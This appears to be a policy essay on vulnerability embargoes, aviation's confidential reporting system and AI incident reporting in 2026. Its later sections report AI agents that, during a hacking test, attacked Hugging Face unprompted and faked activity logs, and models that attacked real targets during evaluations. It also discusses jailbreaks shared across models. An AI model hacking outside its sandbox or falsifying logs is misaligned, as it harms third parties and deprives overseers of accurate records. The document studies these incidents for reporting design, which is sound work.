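Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to the three chip companies on June 1, 2017. The companies eventually agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. But Linux developers write their code in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change, with little explanation, to how the kernel handles memory. In late December an AMD engineer wrote publicly that AMD chips didn't need the change and gave a technical reason, which was a strong clue to the flaw. The technology site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel chips on January 2. The companies published the next day, six days early.

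Many organizations that needed to prepare heard nothing before the public announcement. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed US-CERT, the federal government's cyber response team, because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. CERT/CC, which coordinates such cases, also learned of the flaws from the public announcement. It first advised that fully removing the weakness required replacing the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing updates. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, got no warning either. Many smaller cloud companies had to start work that week, months after their largest competitors.

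A longer list of recipients would have protected more people but might have leaked sooner. The short list also gave its members a commercial advantage, since the large cloud companies on it could tell customers that they were already protected. Frontier developers would likewise be suspected of seeking an advantage if a few of them decided among themselves who should hear about a flaw in everyone's models.

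The embargo was also less secure than it looked, because other people could find the flaws on their own. In 2017, working independently of Horn, teams at Graz University of Technology in Austria and the German company Cyberus Technology found Meltdown, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre. The flaws had been in processors for many years, yet several people found them within months of one another.

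### Rediscovery

People who know about a flaw can promise to keep it secret, but they can't stop someone else from finding it independently. Such rediscovery limits every embargo. The Heartbleed flaw, in software that encrypts web traffic, went unnoticed for more than two years. Then Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017).

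Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organization RAND, examined more than 200 attack programs that used flaws unknown to the software's makers. After a year, others had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The programs remained useful for an average of 6.9 years, though about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

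Herr and colleagues looked for duplicates among more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. These percentages cover a whole dataset collected over several years, so they aren't directly comparable with RAND's annual figure. The study's first version had put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, as Naked Security reported. The researchers lowered their estimates after discovering that some duplicates came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

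The two studies also used different samples. RAND studied flaws from a private stockpile and could count a rediscovery only if the second finder disclosed it. It would have missed attackers who found the same flaw and kept it secret, so its 5.7% figure may be too low. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching for flaws at the same time, some of them for rewards, which probably raised the number of duplicates.

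If a flaw has a constant yearly chance a of being rediscovered, the chance that it is rediscovered at least once in t years is 1 − (1 − a)^t. For a 90-day embargo, t is 90/365, or about 0.25.

| Length of secrecy | Chance of rediscovery at 5.7% a year | Chance of rediscovery at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 16% |
| 216 days | 3.4% | 34% |
| 2 years | 11% | 75% |

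At RAND's rate, a 90-day embargo looks safe, and even the 216-day embargo on Spectre and Meltdown seems acceptable. The 50% rate only illustrates what faster flaw-finding could do. At that rate, someone else would probably find a secret within two years, however well its owners guarded it.

A high rate of rediscovery also makes a short list of readers less valuable. Suppose again that each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year. With rediscovery at 5.7% a year, cutting the list from 300 readers to 30 reduces the chance that a 90-day secret gets out from about 8% to 2%. With rediscovery at 50%, the same cut reduces it only from about 22% to 16%. If strangers are likely to find the flaw anyway, there is a stronger case for warning more of the people who need to defend themselves.

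The rate of rediscovery varies over time, though. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues found came within a month of the first report. People tend to look in the same places at the same time, perhaps because of a new tool or a recent discovery. An annual average can therefore make the first weeks of an embargo look safer than they are.

### AI and the 2026 debate over embargoes

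By the spring of 2026, AI tools were finding so many flaws that some Linux developers questioned whether embargoes still made sense. In a May 6 email that Peisach (2026) quotes in *Documentation*, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed making public every security bug that AI finds. He called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. On a private list, people reporting bugs could not see what others had already sent, so the developers spent their time sorting duplicates.

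Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that the kernel developers adopted a version of the rule with Linux 7.1. Anyone who uses AI to find a bug must now treat it as public, because the security team has seen several researchers report the same bug, often on the same day. But according to the Linux kernel documentation, they should still not publish the reproducer, so that attackers have to do some of the work themselves. They should say that they have one and give it to the developers privately on request.

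That same month, an embargo on another Linux flaw, nicknamed Dirty Frag, ended early. The flaw let anyone with a basic account on a computer take full control of the machine. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported it privately at the end of April, then sent the details to the distributors' list on May 7. An unrelated third party published attack code that same day, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). After consulting the distributors, Kim also published everything, before a complete patch was available. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches and temporary protections by May 8.

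The Record's *Dirty Frag* says that nobody knows who the third party was, so it is hard to tell whether this was a leak or a rediscovery. Rediscovery is plausible because others already had a reason to search the same area of the kernel. Less than two weeks earlier, the security company Theori had revealed a flaw there called Copy Fail, which it had found with the help of AI.

Some developers still want embargoes. In an April exchange on a security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find whatever an AI-assisted researcher had found. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that this depends on how much the search cost. A flaw found with a small model on a home computer is not much of a secret, but one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find may stay secret longer. Dahlman also pointed out that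 AI had made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and that dropping embargoes would only interrupt the people writing fixes more often.

The period after a fix has become more dangerous as well. Language models can turn a patch into a working attack in about 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Users who take a month to install an update are then exposed for nearly all of that month, even if the researcher has published nothing. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the speed of these attacks and of rediscovery undermines the 90-day model.

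Dahlman's distinction seems right to me as a matter of incentives, but it won't hold for long, since a cheap model may find next year what only an expensive one can find this year.

### Flaws that many AI models share

Jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models have no settled disclosure process like the one for software. Researchers who find such flaws may not know whom to tell or may fear legal trouble, and they often tell only one developer or nobody. In 2025, 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a remedy. Longpre and Appel summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

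Their first proposal is a standard flaw report. It would identify the model, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies that the model's behavior violates, and include a measurement of how often the behavior occurs. Frequency matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A jailbreak that works in one attempt out of 500 is a different problem from one that works in half of them.

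They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected organization, much as CERT/CC does for software. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on many other developers' models, because developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods to teach models to refuse. Many companies also build products on another developer's model, often without saying which one, so a researcher could hardly find every affected organization.

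A jailbreak that works on several developers' models therefore raises the same difficulty as Spectre and Meltdown. If the researcher tells one developer and publishes once that developer has fixed its model, the jailbreak still works on the other models. If the researcher waits for every developer to fix its model, the slowest one determines when the public finds out. A center could set one disclosure date for all of them, as CERT/CC does.

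Embargoes on jailbreaks should be easier in one respect, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for all users at once, without waiting for millions of people to install a patch. But when a developer has released a model's weights for download, it can't change the copies that other people already have. A fix for a jailbreak is also rarely complete, since an attacker may find a new wording that works.

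### The December 2026 cryptography embargo

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding the names of the algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries.

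These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a small patch to a program won't remove them. Fixing them means replacing the vulnerable cryptography with post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST issued to withstand future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. In a sense the fix existed before anyone reported the flaw, but installing it everywhere is a huge job. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migration to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

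The companies have given no date for publishing the details. The natural time would be after the most important systems have switched, but somebody will have to decide which systems those are, and some old devices may never switch. Even then, if the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, publication would let anyone who had recorded old messages decrypt them.

Anthropic handled some earlier findings differently. In July 2026 it published new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use, so delaying publication would not have protected anyone.

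The December embargo showed how hard it is to warn people without telling them what is wrong. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the confusion in *The world is not ending*. On Monday Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency, citing private disclosures from AI companies, urged that encryption upgrades be sped up immediately, but in another statement the same day the government denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement on Saturday was partly meant to calm people.

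A warning without details can also help a rival. Google Project Zero reasons that attackers learn little from the announcement of a flaw in a complicated program, because every such program has flaws. That argument is weaker for cryptography, because the internet depends on a fairly small number of algorithms that experts have spent decades trying to break. If other laboratories learn that an AI model has found a weakness in one, they know that a search is worth paying for.

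Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not alone in doing this research. Both companies made their discoveries in recent months, though their statement does not say whether they found the same weaknesses. They made the statement almost seven months before the end of June 2027. If the chance of rediscovery were 50% a year, there would be about a one in three chance that someone else would find the weaknesses by then. The companies' own systems should be safe by that date, but many other organizations will probably take longer.

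### A safety method has no fix to wait for

The cryptography embargo may last a long time, but publication becomes less dangerous as each system switches to the new standards. The danger of publishing a safety method may not decline in this way. With a training technique that makes a model follow written rules, part of the worry is that attackers could study it for gaps. An embargo suits that worry well because the developer can close the gaps it knows about before publishing.

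The other worry is that a government could use the technique to enforce censorship. The technique would then be working as designed, only with different rules. No patch could prevent this without also making the technique less useful for safety.

A deadline would not help much either. A 90-day deadline pushes a software maker to fix its product, but a method that already works has no flaw to fix. A company could still delay publication for a set period, such as the six months for which Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some papers. This would protect a commercial lead for a while, but a censor could use the technique just as well after six months.

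Rediscovery may end the secrecy in practice, as it has for some cryptographic methods that governments once kept secret. If the chance of rediscovery is 50% a year, the chance that someone else has found the technique reaches 75% after two years. But the first developer might not know, because the second could keep it secret too. Companies that share a restricted method would therefore need to agree on another way to end the secrecy, such as regularly reviewing whether outsiders already have the method and whether withholding it still hinders anyone. Otherwise, they could keep postponing publication, and outside researchers might never check whether the method works.

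## Confidential reporting: how aviation gets people to admit errors

Unlike a software flaw, which stays in the code until someone finds it, a pilot's mistake may leave no trace once the plane has landed. Often only the people who made the mistake know about it, and they risk a fine or suspension if they admit it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers them confidentiality and some protection from punishment.

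### Why pilots report to NASA

After the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first set up a reporting program of its own. Under the terms in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive discipline for everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, willful misconduct, crimes or accidents. But it would protect a reporter's anonymity only on written request, and only as far as the law allowed. The agency already knew from an earlier program on near collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on anonymity.

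The reports also went to the agency that could suspend the pilots who wrote them. The FAA recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. In August 1975, less than four months after the program began, the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to take over the reports. NASA, which cannot suspend pilots, opened the new system in April 1976.

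### One report from cockpit to database

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* recounts how Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, entered the restricted airspace around a busy airport by mistake. Another radio call had covered part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. No one was hurt, but the same mix-up could have killed someone on another day. Accascina reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

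A pilot in that position fills in a form online or on paper and has to send it within 10 days to qualify for protection from a penalty. The top of the form is an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics who look for urgent hazards and group reports of the same event. One of them may telephone the pilot to clarify a detail. NASA then returns the identification strip to the pilot and keeps no copy, so the pilot has proof of reporting and NASA can no longer look up who filed the report. The analysts also remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original report.

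If the report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA may send an alert to whoever is responsible, but it cannot make them act. In 2023 an alert about confusing pavement markings led Los Angeles International Airport to promise a larger painted X in a better position. Another alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for planes to circle while waiting near the same navigation beacon. Alerts are rare. NASA issued 36 in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received that month.

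Other reports go into the public database or the monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Many receive only a basic classification. According to an older InvestigateWest article, analysts fully processed only 20% of reports, and the system's director at the time blamed a budget that had not grown since 1997.

ASRS's workload has grown from about 400 reports a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. It averaged 11,000 a month in the first half of 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). Some of these reports are copies that airlines forward from their own internal systems, so the number of pilots who choose to write to NASA is smaller than the number of reports.

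### What the immunity covers

ASRS gives pilots narrower protection than the immunity people often describe. Under the FAA's current rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that a pilot broke a regulation. It waives only the penalty, meaning a fine or the suspension of the pilot's certificate.

To get the waiver, the pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently, and the event must not involve a crime or an accident or show that the pilot lacks the competence or qualifications to fly. The pilot must also prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the day the pilot learned of it or should have. Finally, the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years, so a finding makes the pilot ineligible for the next five years even when the penalty is waived.

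A separate rule bars the FAA from using the report itself as evidence, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The waiver covers cases the FAA learns about in some other way. If a controller had noticed Accascina's plane on radar, the FAA could have opened a case from the radar record. Accascina could then have produced the strip and avoided a suspension, but not the finding of a violation. A pilot who had crossed the boundary on purpose to save time could not have used the strip to avoid a suspension.

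If the mistake had ended in a crash, NASA would have passed the report, with the pilot's name on it, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department, also with names attached. NASA tells people not to send it such reports. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never had a breach of confidentiality with any other report.

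Under the current waiver, each pilot needs their own report, which gives both members of a crew a reason to file. The FAA's 1975 offer was more generous in this respect. It covered everyone involved as soon as one of them reported, because the FAA worried that people would otherwise keep quiet to protect colleagues. A separate program covers air traffic controllers.

### Programs inside the airlines

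ASRS soon has no record of who filed a report, so it cannot retrain a pilot as airlines' own programs can. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their company, and representatives of the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union review the reports together. The reviewers can ask more questions, recommend training or have the company rewrite a procedure. In return for employees' openness, the FAA generally agrees not to punish honest mistakes. An ASAP therefore depends on the relationship among the three parties, whereas an ASRS reporter needs to trust only NASA.

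Small operators can share a reporting program. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs one that had 292 participating members in the first half of 2025. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports that year about 1,458 events, since several people often report the same event.

Flight-data monitoring can reveal errors without anyone admitting them. The airline downloads data from its planes' recorders and looks for events such as an approach that was too fast. Crews cannot choose which flights to include. They and their airline still need a promise about how others will use the data, and the FAA generally agrees not to use it for punishment.

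The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) pools reports and flight data from many airlines with the government's own data. An airline can then learn that crews at other airlines keep getting the same cockpit warning at the same airport. ASIAS is closer than ASRS to what frontier developers would need, because its members are competing companies.

### What a count of reports can show

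The expected number of reports is N × r × q, where N is the number of flights, r is how often something goes wrong on a flight, and q is the share of those events that people report. Nobody can work out r from the reports alone, because a rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, that there are more flights, or that crews have become more willing to report.

A fall in reports doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become safer. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, but the pandemic had also sharply reduced the number of flights. Reports to the charter operators' program fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested that the season, better safety and less willingness to report could all have contributed.

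The waiver also affects what people report. Pilots have the strongest reason to file when they have broken a rule and a controller may have noticed, so ASRS probably receives more reports of these events than of equally dangerous events that involved no violation.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) raises the same problems with counts of AI incidents, since a system may appear more often because more people use it. It recommends estimating use and harm separately, and relying more on trends than on totals. Trends help if the share of events reported stays roughly the same, but a new reporting form or a famous accident could change that share quickly.

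Investigators can sometimes use other evidence to estimate the share of incidents that get reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Reporting is probably less complete for misheard instructions, which leave much less evidence than bird strikes, where there is often a dent or a carcass.

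It is even harder to tell how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same 50 years. NASA calls the number "unknowable". It credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts nonessential activity during critical parts of a flight, and with a role in the origins of the system that warns crews of nearby aircraft. These are important changes, but NASA is describing its own program. Still, ASRS costs little and sometimes gets a misleading chart corrected, so it would be worth keeping even if it prevented only a few crashes.

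### The January 2025 collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington, DC. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. Six weeks later the NTSB announced that it had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial airplanes and helicopters at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. There were 944,179 commercial operations in that period, according to Michigan Public (2025). In 85 of the events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

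Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said at the time that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA was always free to use, FlightGlobal reported. The final analysis suggests that the data instead came from ARIA, an automated FAA system that uses aircraft positions to flag risky encounters. ARIA recorded an average of 390 encounters a month over the same 39 months, which comes to almost exactly 15,214. The monthly averages in this table are taken or calculated from Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

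| What investigators counted around the airport | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Cockpit alerts telling a crew how to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
| Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
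| Helicopters on two nearby routes that came within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |

Most of the 15,214 events were probably routine. Controllers at the airport regularly let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight, which often brought the two fairly close together. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so the number of problem events an analyst found depended on which system they consulted.

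The few reports that pilots filed were good. Together with reports in other systems, they described crowded airspace, trouble with radio communication, one controller doing two jobs, and helicopters flying above their recommended altitude. Investigators found all of the same problems after the crash.

The information was also scattered across organizations. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had its own pilots' reports and some data from ASIAS, but not the FAA's position data. The Army took no part in ASIAS, and its own safety system had no record of near misses in the area, according to the slides in Price's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off alerts in airliners. One changed its procedures when it found out.

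The FAA's air traffic organization had most of the data and still missed the danger. ARIA produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same event. Staff in the airport tower had marked a hotspot where the aircraft later collided. They proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but the organization above them resisted. Price also found that the air traffic organization's employees feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

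The NTSB said the probable cause of the accident included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on warnings, as well as the placement of the helicopter route so close to the path of landing planes. In March 2025, after the crash, the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

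Pilots and controllers had reported the danger, but the FAA lacked a reliable way to turn their reports into a decision to move the route. The failure was therefore not mainly one of confidentiality. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) similarly warns that collecting information about AI incidents does not by itself reduce risk. An AI reporting system would need someone required to answer each serious warning, preferably by a deadline.

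### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From this comparison they identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make. ASRS handles them as follows.

| Dimension | Main options | ASRS |
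|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Mostly aviation workers, to an agency that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the danger had developed | Hazard, dangerous situation, near miss or actual harm | Mostly the first three |
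| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential at first, then anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and public disclosure |

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A regulator that wants to punish companies needs names and evidence, but people who fear punishment will leave both out of their reports. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to serve both goals, and they suggest building separate ones.

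Near misses are especially useful for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of them. Mandatory reporting of actual harm is also useful. Another study they cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

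Copying ASRS does not guarantee the same result. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railroads on the same model, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. This is probably the most useful comparison for AI, because the operator and much of the design are the same but the industry is different. Wei and Heim's sample may make reporting look easier than it is, because they picked industries where it was already well established.

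The aviation model probably would not transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete in ways that discourage openness, and have been reluctant to reveal technical details that others would need to learn from an incident. A general-purpose model can cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a school, which means reports would have to come from a much wider range of people. AI companies also have almost no unions to help run a program like the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP).

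### Six companies are a small crowd

Removing names protects the identity of pilots, as it does for banks in FS-ISAC, because there are so many of them. ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026 alone. If each detail in a report ruled out half of the remaining pilots, a reader would need about 12 details to identify the one who wrote it. NASA's analysts can therefore leave in quite a lot of detail, such as the aircraft type and the weather, without making the pilot identifiable.

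Suppose that only six companies train frontier models and one sends in an unsigned report. If the report mentions a feature that only two of the companies' models have, only those two companies could have sent it. Two or three details of this kind would be enough to identify the company.

The other companies can narrow down the source even further, because each can rule itself out. If the report contains no revealing details, each of them has five suspects instead of six. If it mentions a feature that only two companies share, the four companies without it have a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and the other company with it knows for certain who reported. This matters because the reporting company is likely to worry about rivals in particular.

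Removing the feature from the report would help hide which model was involved, but the feature may be the cause of the incident. A report about a misheard radio call is still useful without the airline's name, since every airline uses radio. But an engineer learns little from "An agent interfered with its monitoring" without knowing what kind of monitoring it was and how the agent got around it. The best evidence may be a record of the agent's written reasoning, but its style could also identify the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that organizations have no secure system for sharing such records.

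The operator could also wait until several companies have reported the same kind of incident, then publish a single account of them all, but this would delay publication. If each of the six companies has one such incident every two years, the group has three a year, so the third report arrives after about a year on average. By then, several of the companies may have replaced the models involved.

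A neutral body could instead learn the company's identity and investigate in detail, while telling rivals only what they need to change. Accascina wants AI reporting to follow ASRS, with confidential reports and public lessons, and objects that the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) has no public body to play the role NASA plays in ASRS. A neutral body would protect technical secrets better than a shared database would, though rivals might still guess where a lesson came from. Where guessing is easy, it may be simpler to let members see who sent each report and bind them to rules about how they use the information.

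### Protecting an employee and protecting a company

ASRS mainly protects individuals. A pilot can report a mistake without the airline's permission, and the FAA agrees not to fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license for it. An engineer at a frontier developer has no license for a regulator to suspend. The engineer would mainly worry about losing the job or being sued for revealing the company's secrets, and a regulator's waiver wouldn't prevent either.

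Leaving the engineer's name off a report may not stop the employer from identifying them. If the report describes an experiment that only eight people knew about, the company can check which of them opened the files. The body that receives the report would have to conceal the engineer's identity from the company as carefully as it conceals the company's identity from rivals. That could mean withholding details the company needs to find the problem. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified persists even in anonymous systems, so engineers would probably also need legal protection against dismissal.

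A company worries instead about regulators, lawsuits and competitors. Protecting it from a fine might persuade its managers to report an incident, but would not stop them from punishing an employee who reported it first. Protecting the employee would not reassure the managers, and might make them more careful about who in the company can learn of an incident, which would be bad for safety there.

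A waiver for companies also works only if they think they might otherwise get caught. On average, the waiver saves a company the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator would have discovered the violation on its own. If the fine is $1 million, the waiver is worth $500,000 when the chance of discovery is 50%, but only $10,000 when it is 1%. A company could easily decide that the legal risk and embarrassment of reporting outweigh a $10,000 saving.

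Pilots know that controllers can see them on radar. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, pointed out that outsiders have no similar view of AI companies, and doubted that lawmakers would offer the companies immunity anyway. An incident may be harder to discover if it stays on the developer's own servers than if it harms another company. Independent inspections or protected reports from employees would make discovery more likely, giving the company a stronger reason to report first.

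Lawmakers would then have to decide whether an employee's report also earns the company a waiver. Under the FAA's 1975 terms it would, because one report covered everyone involved. That would make employees less afraid that reporting would harm their colleagues, but it would also let the company benefit from a report it had tried to prevent. Under the current terms, only the person who files gets the waiver, so a company that wanted one would have to send its own report in time.

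## Incident reporting for AI in 2026

AI has no established equivalent of NASA's aviation reporting system. Several governments and an industry alliance began building or revising reporting schemes in 2026, many of them after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut it down and announced it on July 16. It described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and identified an AI agent as the likely attacker. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and said so publicly on July 21. It had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The models reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and attacked it without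 being told to.

OpenAI later let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, examine part of the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident.

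California already had an AI incident reporting law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. But at a hearing on August 10, an official from that office said the hack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the hack did neither. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill before it passed, limiting some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

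SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law makes an exception for deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the faked logs fell outside the exception.

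State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders had opposed it, but after the breach the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI. But the EU does not require independent investigations of such incidents or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

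### Five reporting schemes

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Three federal agencies issued voluntary practices in October 2026. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organizations, has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

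| Scheme | How binding, and how fast | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026. 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception by a model | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027. 72 hours. | Critical safety incidents | The state government |
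| EU rules | Law. Two to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm. | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Federal key practices | Voluntary guidance | Incidents in which an agent escapes its operator's control, and near misses | Affected parties, federal agencies and the public |
| SAFE | Draft rules for voluntary members. Four business days. | Unauthorized access to another organization's systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses | SAFE and the affected organizations |

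The EU deadlines come from the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's 24-hour rule appears in Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026).

The California reports are confidential. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services but cannot obtain companies' reports through a records request. The office shares the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what a company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025). Large developers also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. These summaries are also confidential, so rival developers learn little from either kind of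 report, although they may be best able to use the information.

SAFE puts more emphasis on spreading lessons. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft on August 4 and asked for comments, so its terms may change. Under the draft, members would file an initial confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would also warn affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a "credible" exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies. It might publish tests and detection rules for others to reuse, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE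 Working Group* (2026).

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a member would have to report an agent that attacked a real system even if it believed it was in a simulation. This matters because companies test models' hacking ability in simulated networks. On July 31 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). One attack reached a real cybersecurity company.

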